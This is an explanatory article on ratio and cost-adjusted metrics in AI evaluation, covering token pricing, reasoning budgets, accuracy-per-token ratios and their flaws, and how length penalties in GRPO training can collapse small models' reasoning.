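# Ratio and cost-adjusted metrics in AI evaluation

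## Scores, budgets and costs in AI evaluation

Cost-adjusted metrics combine an AI system's performance on a test with the resources it used, as in accuracy per token or dollars per solved task. Evaluators' interest in them has grown since 2024, because developers have found reliable ways to raise a trained model's score by letting it compute for longer. Two scores on the same test may therefore have cost very different amounts to produce.

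### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The score measures how well a system does, usually as the share of tasks it solves (its accuracy). A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right scores 80%.

Benchmarks differ in how they grade answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks. One was TerminalBench, where the model completes tasks at a command line and small test programs decide whether it passed. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a second language model marks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote, and a reply can earn partial credit. A model also marks Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, but each answer is either right or wrong.

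None of these rules accounts for the cost of producing an answer. This did little harm while models gave only one short answer to each question.

### Tokens and prices

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Companies that sell access to models charge one price for input tokens, the text a model receives, and usually a higher one for output tokens, the text it generates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for instance, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. The cost of a task follows directly, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, writes it this way:

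cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Averaging this over all the tasks in a benchmark gives the cost per task.

Reasoning models generate a long working text before they answer. OpenAI hides these reasoning tokens from the user but bills them as output. A sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. At the Fable 5.2 prices, a request of that size would cost about 4.8 cents, including roughly 4.1 cents for the reasoning.

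The price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer. In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones and found that the open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens. Open models also differed from each other. On a contest problem about six apple trees, DeepSeek's R1-0528 generated 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated 268. Even at a tenth of gpt-oss-120b's price per token, R1-0528's reasoning would have cost more. Nous Research used fewer than two dozen prompts, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but the general point doesn't depend on them.

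### Steps and scaffolds

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works through a task in steps. The model writes an action, such as a command to run, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then writes the next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools and memory and runs this loop.

Steps are expensive because the history of the run usually goes back into the model each time. SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, usually has a limit of 250 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues put at about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a step. Presumably most of these are text the model has already processed. Providers discount repeated input. Anthropic, for example, charges $0.20 per million tokens for it on Fable 5.2, against the usual $8. Some scaffolds also replace older steps with a summary.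 Two scaffolds that handle history differently can therefore cost quite different amounts to run with the same model.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that records the accuracy and cost of every agent run, reports "drastic differences" in both depending on the choice of scaffold. An agent's score measures the model and scaffold together, so it is a little misleading to print it beside the model's name alone.

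### Reasoning effort and budgets

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. Anthropic's current models offer up to five levels, listed on its *Effort* page as low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and OpenAI has a similar scale. Higher effort lengthens the hidden reasoning. It also makes the model read more files, check more of its work and get further through a long task before it returns to the user, according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

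Level names are not reliably comparable between models. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Defaults also differ, with Claude Opus 5 set to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. An evaluator who compared the two Opus models at their defaults would be testing the newer one at a lower level, possibly without noticing.

A budget is the most tokens, money, time or steps that a system may use on a task, and the run ends when the system reaches it. Effort, by contrast, only influences the model's behavior; Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI notes in its guide that a model can reach a hard limit while it is still reasoning, before it has written any visible answer. The user still pays for those tokens, and a benchmark would count the task as failed.

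Budget and cost are easy to confuse. A budget is the most a system can spend, and its cost is what it does spend. Under a budget of a million tokens, one system may stop after 20,000 because it has an answer, and another may use all of them. An evaluator who reports only the budget therefore doesn't show how much each system used.

### Why spending moves the score

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Developers have known for some time that more of it can help. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the o1 model in September 2024, reported that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more time spent thinking. Zhai, Li and Xiao (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, list extended reasoning, search and repeated sampling as uses for the extra computation.

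Extended reasoning lets a model try an approach, find that it fails and try another. With tools, an agent can also run a program it has written and use the error message to repair it, and each round of running and repairing takes more tokens.

Repeated attempts can raise a system's score without improving the model. Suppose a system solves a certain task one time in five, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*, which is 20% for one attempt and 89% for ten. A person or program then has to pick the right attempt out of the ten. This is often easy in programming, since the code either passes its tests or doesn't. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, quotes figures for AlphaCode, a program-writing system from DeepMind, whose score rose from almost nothing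 to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

Retries help less when nothing checks the answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. When the model learned after each submission whether it was right, the score rose 25.2 percentage points above that of the first submissions. When it got only an acknowledgement, the score rose 9.3 points. A run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, so even the smaller gain overstates the benefit to a user without the answer key, who would not know which submission to believe.

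An evaluator therefore has to decide how an agent may use its tokens, as well as how many it gets. *More compute, more capability*, an article by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes serial use, where the agent makes one long attempt and can explore and correct itself, from parallel use, where it makes several shorter attempts. The same number of tokens can produce different scores under the two arrangements.

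How much budget affects scores depends on the test. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a tenfold increase in budget added about 12 points on a set of 12 hard mathematics problems, while a far larger increase added almost nothing on HealthBench.

### How cost came into the results

The case that made the problem hard to ignore came in December 2024. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on the same 100 puzzles in two configurations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results:

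| Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 172 times the compute for 11.8 more points. For comparison, ARC Prize estimated that it could pay a person about $5 per puzzle. Either percentage could be reported as o3's score, and a reader who saw only one could not tell which configuration produced it. Only the cheaper run met the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit. ARC Prize announced that efficiency was now "a required metric" in its reports, with cost as a first stand-in. Cost has not been a stable measure, as ARC Prize has since repriced the runs twice. The run costs above use a rate of $80 per million tokens, which it adopted a year later.

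There are scientific and practical reasons to count cost in AI evaluations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that if a new method beats an old one on a different budget, nobody can tell whether the method or the spending made the difference. Kapoor and colleagues' *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) had already argued that agent evaluations must control for cost. Buyers also have little use for an agent that solves a task too slowly or too expensively to be worth running. Evaluators have to pay for their own runs, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* left one model out of one benchmark after estimating that the run would cost about $20,000.

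Published results still differ in whether they show cost alongside scores. The benchmark table that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 gives scores at each model's highest available effort and marks the exceptions. On one coding test, for example, it compares Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. The table has no column for tokens or dollars. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task and draws a line connecting a single model's results at different reasoning levels.

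Evaluators can report score and cost together in four main ways. Ratio metrics, such as accuracy per token, divide one by the other. Composite scores combine them with some other formula, such as the money value of the correct answers minus the cost of producing them. A Pareto frontier keeps the two numbers separate and consists of the systems that no other system beats on one without doing worse on the other. A score curve shows a single system's score across a range of budgets.

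METR starts its review from score curves, which show how the score changes with spending and from which the other metrics are in a sense derived. The usual benchmark result is one point on the curve, the score at a fixed level of spending. One can also fix the score and measure how much a system must spend to reach it. METR's review deliberately avoids recommending a metric for each situation, but it does say that the plain score at a reasonable budget is enough where extra spending hardly changes the score. Choosing a metric is harder where the curve is still climbing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of agent costs, recommends that evaluators report the raw measures before combining them, since a combined number can hide a cost that has only moved from one place to another.

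### Four invented systems

The choice between these methods is easier to think about with small numbers. The four systems below and their results are invented. Each system takes the same multiple-choice test, with four options per question.

| System (invented) | Tokens spent per question | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 1 | 25% |
| Small | 200 | 60% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 80% |
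| Large | 10,000 | 92% |

Guesser picks a letter at random. One option in four is right, so it answers about a quarter of the questions correctly by chance. The other three work on the question before answering, and each takes longer than the one above it in the table.

Large has the highest score and Guesser the smallest bill, but hardly anyone would want Guesser. Which of the other three is best depends on the use. A firm sorting ten million customer messages might be happy with Small, while a pharmacist checking doses might find even Large too unreliable. Someone measuring how much these systems know might not care about the bill until they learned that Medium never had the chance to spend as much as Large. Any single number that ranks the four systems reflects decisions about these matters, often unstated. Which numbers let a reader judge what a system can do, and at what price?

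## Accuracy per token and score per dollar

The simplest way to put score and cost into one number is to divide. Accuracy per token is the share of questions a system answers correctly, divided by the average number of tokens it spends on a question. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, multiply the result by 1,000, which gives the number of correct answers a system produces for every 1,000 tokens it generates:

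correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × accuracy ÷ average tokens per question

Dividing the total number of correct answers by the total number of tokens gives the same figure, but averaging the ratios for individual questions does not. Score per dollar uses the average cost per question instead of tokens. The table shows both metrics for the four invented systems, assuming that all tokens are priced at $40 per million, the output price of Claude Fable 5.2.

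| System (invented) | Score | Tokens per question | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | Correct answers per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25% | 1 | 250 | 6,250 |
| Small | 60% | 200 | 3 | 75 |
| Medium | 80% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Large | 92% | 10,000 | 0.092 | 2.3 |

Guesser ranks first, with 83 times as many correct answers per token as Small and about 2,700 times as many as Large.

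The last two columns rank the systems in the same order because all four cost the same per token. Prices differ among real systems. If Medium ran on a model that cost $4 per million tokens, it would produce 200 correct answers per dollar and overtake Small, but it would still produce 0.8 correct answers per thousand tokens.

### Why guessing wins

On a chart with tokens or dollars on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, all systems with the same ratio lie on one straight line through the origin, and a steeper line means a higher ratio. A system that scores 8% with 100 tokens and one that scores 0.8% with ten are both on Medium's line, but neither scores high enough to replace Medium.

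Guessing scores about 25% on this test, however few tokens it uses. A guess that uses *c* tokens has a ratio of 0.25/*c*, which doubles each time *c* halves and has no upper limit. Guesser can't use less than one token, but a program that prints "A" without calling a model costs almost nothing to run. Even a system that answered every question correctly would have to use fewer than four tokens per question to beat Guesser.

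The number of correct answers per dollar does have an upper limit if input tokens cost money. Suppose Guesser is a model that charges Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens and answers at random. With 100-token questions, Guesser gets 298 correct answers per dollar and Small gets 68. With 1,000-token questions, Guesser gets 31 and Small gets 37.5. Small overtakes Guesser at about 700 tokens, so the ranking depends on question length.

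Random guessing scores almost zero on many tests, such as competition problems with numerical answers. On these tests, how accuracy per token changes with the token budget depends on the score curve. Suppose a system scores 0 with up to 100 tokens and 1 − 100/*c* with a larger budget of *c* tokens. It scores 50% with 200 tokens, 90% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000, and each extra token beyond the first 100 adds less than the one before.

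Using more tokens raises this system's ratio as long as the extra tokens add more score per token than the average so far, and lowers it after that. The ratio therefore peaks where the marginal return equals the average return, or *s*′(*c*) = *s*(*c*)/*c*. For this system that happens at 200 tokens, where both returns are a quarter of a percentage point per token. Few users would want to stop there, because the system still gets half its questions wrong and another 100 tokens would raise its score to 67%.

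If returns diminish from the first token, the ratio only falls as the system uses more tokens. A system that scores *c*/(*c* + 100) has a ratio of 1/(*c* + 100), which is highest at *c* = 0, where the score is also 0.

The same pattern appears in an experiment on a real model. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cut a model's reasoning short on 500 mathematics problems and made it answer at once. The model kept over 90% of its originally correct answers when given the first three-quarters of its reasoning, about three-quarters of them when given half, and nearly half of them when given one quarter. The first cut is a good trade, and the experiment makes a fair case that the end of the reasoning was mostly redundant. But correct answers per token rise with every cut. Compared with full reasoning, they are at least a fifth higher after the first cut, about half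 higher after the second, and nearly double after the third, when the model has lost just over half of its originally correct answers.

### The price inside a ratio

Ratios are appealing partly because they seem to require no judgment about what a correct answer is worth. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) makes a similar point about investment. Subtracting risk from return requires choosing a weight for the risk, which may be subjective. The Sharpe ratio, which divides return by risk, looks more straightforward.

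Dividing score by cost still puts a weight on cost. R. Jagannathan proved the key theorem in 1966, and Werner Dinkelbach gave a simpler proof and an algorithm a year later in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues state the theorem compactly in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (1976). Let *f* be the score and *g* the cost, which must be positive. The maximum of *f*/*g* is *r* exactly when the maximum of *f* − *r* × *g* is zero, so *r* is the weight on cost.

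To prove this, let *r* be the best ratio available. Then *f*/*g* ≤ *r* for every system, so *f* − *r* × *g* ≤ 0, with equality only for a system that reaches the best ratio. Conversely, anyone who picks the system with the highest ratio also picks the system with the highest score minus *r* times cost, even if they never thought of *r* as a price.

Guesser has the best ratio of the four systems, at 0.25 correct answers per token. Maximizing accuracy per token therefore means maximizing accuracy minus 0.25 times tokens, which makes one correct answer worth four tokens, or about a sixtieth of a cent at $40 per million tokens. This price is Guesser's cost per correct answer, not one chosen by a user, and the ratio applies it to the other three systems.

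Dinkelbach's algorithm shows how the price of a correct answer gets so low. It starts from any system, sets the price to the number of tokens that system uses per correct answer, and finds the system with the highest net value, which is the value of its correct answers at that price minus the tokens it uses. That system's tokens per correct answer become the next price, and the process repeats until no system has a net value above zero. Musluoglu and Bertrand (2025) review the procedure for engineers in *Distributed Adaptive Signal Fusion for Fractional Programs* and note that its basic results don't require the functions to be convex. It therefore also works on a plain list of four systems. The table starts from Large and gives net values in tokens per question.

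| Value of a correct answer | Guesser | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,870 tokens (Large's cost) | 2,716 | 6,322 | 7,696 | 0 |
| 1,250 tokens (Medium's cost) | 312 | 550 | 0 | −8,850 |
| 333 tokens (Small's cost) | 82 | 0 | −733 | −9,693 |
| 4 tokens (Guesser's cost) | 0 | −198 | −997 | −9,996 |

If a correct answer is valued at Large's price, Medium is the best buy. At Medium's price, the best buy is Small, and at Small's price it is Guesser. Each step lowers the value assigned to a correct answer, until only Guesser is worth buying.

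The number of tokens a correct answer is worth also depends on which systems are compared. Without Guesser, it would be 333. If someone added a guesser that used fewer tokens, it would be less than four. A user who knows what a correct answer is worth to them can use that figure directly, and it won't change when a new system is added.

### Repairs

The obvious way to fix a metric that ranks Guesser first is to subtract the score expected from guessing. The Sharpe ratio in finance makes a similar adjustment by counting only the return above what an investor could earn without risk. With 25 points taken off each score, Guesser's ratio falls to zero and Small leads with 1.75 correct answers above chance per 1,000 tokens, followed by Medium with 0.55 and Large with 0.067.

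Subtracting the 25% chance score does little more than remove a guesser that scores exactly 25%. A one-token system needs only 25.2% to overtake Small again, and Guesser would reach that by luck nearly half the time on a test of 1,000 questions. A slightly better strategy, such as always choosing the longest option, might score 30% on a carelessly written test and would still have a ratio of 50 after the subtraction.

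A minimum accuracy is more robust. If the evaluator ignores every system below 50%, Small wins. With a minimum of 70%, Medium wins, and with 90%, only Large is left. The threshold then mostly determines the winner, and the ratio only ranks the systems that meet it. That may be a sensible way to choose, but the evaluator has to justify the threshold, and a system at 69.9% is excluded from a ranking that one at 70% could win.

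Evaluators can also exclude trivial systems by hand. Dropping Guesser puts Small first, with its ratio of 3. But it isn't always clear which systems are trivial. If Small's model were told to answer immediately with one letter and scored 40%, its ratio would be 400. It would still be a real model attempting the questions, so it is hard to say on what grounds an evaluator should exclude it.

| Rule | Winner | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
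|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | Guesser | 250 |
| Subtract the 25% chance score | Small | 1.75 (above chance) |
| Require at least 50% | Small | 3 |
| Require at least 70% | Medium | 0.8 |
| Require at least 90% | Large | 0.092 |
| Drop Guesser by hand | Small | 3 |

Another correction penalizes wrong answers. *From Long to Short* (Han, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem it addresses. On a collection of contest problems, Llama-3.1-8B with a plain prompt scored 5.6%, and its correct answers averaged 13 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning. That is 4.3 correct answers per 1,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B, using the paper's method for shortening its reasoning, scored 83.3% with 4,140 tokens, or only 0.2 correct answers per 1,000 tokens. The paper's corrected length counts each right answer at its own length and each wrong answer at the length of the longest wrong response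 times a penalty factor greater than one. This raises Llama's length to 11,623 tokens and Qwen's to 8,878, which puts Qwen ahead by about 19 to 1.

The correction works there because some of Llama's wrong answers were extremely long. It would not work on Guesser, whose wrong answers are as short as its right ones. With a penalty factor of two, Guesser's corrected length is 1.75 tokens and its ratio is 143, while Small's ratio is 2.1 if its answers are all equally long.

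### Ratios in published rankings

Published comparisons don't include random guessers, so the practical question is whether the ratio misleads among serious candidates. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) put 570 multiple-choice questions to four models in seven tones of voice, from sycophantic to threatening, ten times each. One of its measures is correct answers per 100,000 output tokens, on which a random guesser would get 25,000 and the best real result was 399. *Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) measured accuracy points per 100 tokens for five reasoning models on applied mathematics. It compared its own method, F-1, which has the model write down the governing equations before solving, with a plain prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for a program.

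| Comparison | Highest ratio | Its accuracy | Most accurate | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, ChatGPT-4o | Rude | 89.0% | Rude | 89.0% |
| Tones, ChatGPT-5-nano | Rude | 86.8% | Very rude | 87.0% |
| Tones, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rude | 87.7% | Neutral | 90.1% |
| Tones, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Neutral | 88.3% | Neutral | 88.3% |
| Prompts, all benchmarks and models | F-1 | 61.1% | F-1 | 61.1% |
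| Prompts, IMO-Bench, all models | Program | 36.2% | Plain | 43.0% |
| Prompts, OlympiadBench, GPT-5 | Plain | 58.8% | F-1 | 65.8% |

The option with the highest ratio was often also the most accurate, and in one more case it was close, but the exceptions are not small. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tone with the highest ratio was the least accurate of the seven. It used 9% fewer tokens than the neutral tone but made a quarter more mistakes. On IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-style problems, asking for a program gave the highest ratio but the lowest accuracy of the four methods.

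In the tone experiment, the tone with the highest accuracy per token was the one that used the fewest tokens, for all four models. Accuracy varied by at most three points between tones, while token use varied by between 13% and 44%, so ranking the tones by the ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by token count. This will happen whenever the candidates are all fairly accurate. A rise from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the errors but raises accuracy by only a tenth, so a system that uses 10% more tokens to achieve it ends up with the same ratio.

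Accuracy per token can also favor the less accurate of two models because it uses fewer tokens. In Kaiser and colleagues' tests on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and o3 89%, but GPT-5 had the lower ratio because it used 6,897 tokens per puzzle to o3's 5,869. Across 25 models, the rankings by accuracy and by ratio had a correlation of 0.63. The difference in ratio is larger when one model runs in two modes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen-4B scored 77.1% with 8,728 tokens when thinking was on and 53.0% with 1,943 when it was off, so its ratio was about three times higher with thinking off.

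Kaiser and colleagues report some evidence in favor of the ratio. They ranked 14 open models on four benchmarks and checked how well the ranking on one benchmark predicted the ranking on another. The median correlation was 0.64 for the ratio and 0.34 for accuracy. So the ratio seems to reflect a fairly stable trait of each model, probably in large part how wordy it is. Knowing this is useful, but it isn't enough to decide which model to use.

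Their main complaint is that a low ratio has several possible causes. They split it into parts:

ratio = 1,000 × (share of runs that finish) × (share of finished runs that are correct) ÷ (average tokens)

Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the token limit first. Many weaker models finished with wrong answers. Others could be right but use more tokens than they need. An engineer would respond differently in each case, for instance by raising the limit for Gemini, but the single number doesn't show which problem a model has.

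### Training models to be brief

Developers train models for brevity as well as ranking them by it, and the results give some idea of what happens when a system keeps improving on a measure that combines correctness with length.

In reinforcement learning a model answers problems, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem several times and grades each answer against the others:

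advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, length doesn't affect it. Developers add a length penalty to discourage rambling, but this sometimes severely degrades the model's reasoning.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied this failure on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with groups of 16 answers and 1,200 training steps. They count a run as collapsed when its average reasoning length is below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on their main test of 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

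Their explanation supposes that the reward for a wrong answer falls a little with every token. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong dominates, and the length term only slightly favors shorter wrong answers. When all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales these tiny differences to a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, the shorter wrong answer gets an advantage of 1 and the longer one −1, whether the penalty is large or tiny. Training then makes short wrong answers more likely. On problems the model solves one time in five, all 16 answers are wrong in about 3% of groups. A model that reasons less also fails more often, which produces more such groups.

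Lee and colleagues go further and say that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge. Their example of two answers doesn't show this, since the advantage there stays at 1, and in a group of 16 it can't exceed about 4. The mechanism works without unlimited growth because the size of the penalty cancels out.

The runs that tested the explanation all gave correct answers a bonus for brevity, but differed in β, the weight on the length term for wrong answers. The table gives the results after 1,200 steps. Its token counts include the written solution as well as the reasoning, so they can't be compared directly with the 500-token threshold.

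| Weight β for wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive weight on the length term for wrong answers collapsed, even at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus for correct answers. So did one of the two runs with a weight of zero. At step 400 it looked like the better of the pair, with 87.8% accuracy and far fewer tokens than the other, but by step 800 its accuracy had fallen to 67.8%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the same arithmetic applied to correct answers. When all the answers are right, only their length distinguishes them, and the model can end up shortening its successful reasoning until it stops working.

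These runs are weaker evidence for the account of wrong answers than they seem. Their printed formula subtracts β × (1 − length/limit) from the reward of a wrong answer, which penalizes short mistakes most, the reverse of the penalty in the analysis. With a weight of 0.10 and the study's limit of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer of 800 tokens loses 0.09 and one of 8,000 loses 0.002. The code may differ from the formula. If it doesn't, something else caused the collapse, and the bonus for short correct answers is the obvious candidate. One of the two runs with that bonus alone collapsed. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, three in a row would collapse one time in eight. GRPO-LEAD, a published method that gives every wrong answer a flat −1 in Lee and colleagues' version, also collapsed.

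The clearest evidence for their account comes from a simpler setup, GRPO+LP, whose reward is correctness minus 0.3 × length/limit for every answer, right or wrong. This reward does penalize long wrong answers most. Accuracy ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens, while a run with no length term stayed at 88.8%. It seems safe to conclude that steady pressure for brevity can wreck training in a small model under GRPO, but it is less clear how much of the damage comes through wrong answers.

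*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem and attributes it to a different part of the arithmetic. In the scheme it analyzes, correct answers lose a little for each token, while wrong answers get zero whatever their length. The wrong answers therefore count as having no length, which lowers the average length that correct answers are compared with. If half the answers in a group are correct and those average 1,000 tokens, each is in effect compared with a length of 500. With a standard length penalty, one 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 81.2% to 76.1%, while its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421. On harder contest problems, the same penalty shortened answers much less and did little harm to accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that the pressure to shorten answers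 is strongest where most are already correct.

Brevity training can shorten output with little or no loss of accuracy. Han, Huang and colleagues reward brevity only in correct answers, scoring each one's length relative to the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. They also mix in reasoning that they have cut short. On olympiad problems, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.6% in accuracy with 46.3% less output. Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, also limits the bonus to correct answers, and it reduces the pressure for brevity whenever accuracy drops by more than two points. Training with ACOER cut output from 5,553 tokens to 2,134, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 88.4%.

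All of these are length penalties, not metrics such as accuracy per token. The instability comes mostly from the training method. GRPO+LP's collapsed model even does worse on the reward it was trained on, roughly 0.66 against 0.75 at step 400, as estimated from its test accuracy and token counts. Dividing accuracy by tokens in an evaluation doesn't create such a feedback loop.

By Dinkelbach's result, however, maximizing correct answers per token is the same as maximizing correctness minus *r* times length, with the length penalty applied to right and wrong answers alike. The GRPO+LP reward has the same form but a different weight on length. In GRPO+LP, a correct answer is worth about 27,000 tokens. For the untrained model, the ratio implies a value of about 6,300 tokens, so training it on the ratio would require a length penalty at least four times as large.

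Lee and colleagues also tested a reward close to a literal ratio. Their implementation of ReCut gives a correct answer a reward of 1 divided by its length and a wrong answer −1 divided by its length. A correct answer of 100 tokens therefore earns 0.01, which is 20 times the 0.0005 earned by a correct answer of 2,000 tokens. ReCut reached 87.6% accuracy with 2,487 tokens at step 400 and then collapsed.

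Dividing accuracy by tokens for the finished models shows what an evaluator would see.

| Training setup | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.16 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 | 0.41 |
| ReCut (collapsed) | 65.6% | 943 | 0.70 |
| GRPO+LP (collapsed) | 68.0% | 561 | 1.21 |

The collapsed models have the highest ratios. GRPO+LP's ratio is three times that of ACOER, which kept nearly all of the original accuracy. Peng and colleagues' penalized model has nearly four times its original ratio on GSM8K. The damage shows in the ratio only on a test too hard for short answers. The model solved nine of the 30 problems on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination before training and none after GRPO+LP.

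## Averaging a ratio over many tasks

A benchmark has dozens or thousands of tasks, and a system uses a different number of tokens on each. Evaluators commonly turn these results into one figure in three ways. They can divide the total number of correct answers by the total number of tokens, which gives the pooled ratio. They can calculate a ratio for each task and average the ratios, counting a failed task as zero. Or they can average the number of tokens used on solved tasks only.

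Two invented systems, X and Y, take a two-question test. X answers one question correctly in 10 tokens and gets the other wrong after 1,990. Y answers both correctly, using 500 tokens on each.

| Method | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correct per 1,000 total tokens | 0.5 | 2 | Y, by 4 to 1 |
| Mean of the per-task ratios (correct per 1,000 tokens) | 50 | 2 | X, by 25 to 1 |
| Tokens per solved task | 10 | 500 | X, by 50 to 1 |

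Y got twice as many answers right with half the tokens, but only the pooled ratio puts it ahead.

### Pooling against averaging

The pooled ratio is an average of the per-task ratios, with each task weighted by the number of tokens used on it. X used 99.5% of its tokens on the task it failed, so that task gets 99.5% of the weight. In the plain mean, the ten-token answer gets half the weight.

Equal weights would make sense for someone who spent the same number of tokens on every question. With 1,000 tokens for each, X could answer its easy question 100 times but would never finish the hard one. That gives 100 correct answers for 2,000 tokens, or 50 per 1,000 as in the table, but users rarely need the same answer 100 times.

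Kaiser and colleagues pool for the related reason that the mean of ratios can give too much weight to "short lucky successes". Suppose Medium, which scores 80% with 1,000 tokens per question, guesses on four questions out of 100, spending one token on each and getting one right. Its mean ratio rises from 0.8 to about 10.8 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, while its pooled ratio rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. However, a system that guesses on every question still ranks first under pooling.

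A larger benchmark doesn't fix the problem. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), on the same choice in mass spectrometry, shows that the bias of the ratio of means shrinks as measurements accumulate, but the bias of the mean of ratios doesn't. A test with 2,000 questions like X's and Y's would still put X ahead by 25 to 1.

Many evaluators pool without using the word. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), for example, divides accuracy by average token use.

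### Counting only solved tasks

There is a reasonable argument for leaving failed runs out of a cost figure. A failed run delivers nothing, so its cost per unit of work has no limit, and averaging it with a successful run gives a figure that describes neither. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on one job of six operations, such as creating a branch and opening a pull request, using seven scaffolds and five models. It computed cost only over runs that completed the job. It reported failed runs separately, and the median failed run used more than twice as many input tokens as the median completed one.

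Without that second figure, the average over solved tasks makes weak systems look better than they are. In Kaiser and colleagues' tests on the CogniLoad puzzles, MiMo-7B-RL had the shortest correct answers, at 2,045 tokens. But it solved only 6% of the puzzles and ranked 24th out of 25 models by the pooled ratio.

The average also depends on which tasks a system solves. Harder problems generally take more tokens, as *OckBench* (2025) found across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, so a system that solves them raises its average. Suppose the test for Small and Medium has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Small solves only the easy ones and uses 200 tokens on every question. Medium solves all the easy ones and half of the hard ones. It uses 150 tokens on each easy question and 2,275 on each hard one, which gives its overall average of 1,000.

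| System (invented) | Tokens per solved task | Tokens per task that both solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 200 |
| Medium | 681 | 150 |

Medium looks more than three times as wasteful as Small, although it used fewer tokens on every question they both solved.

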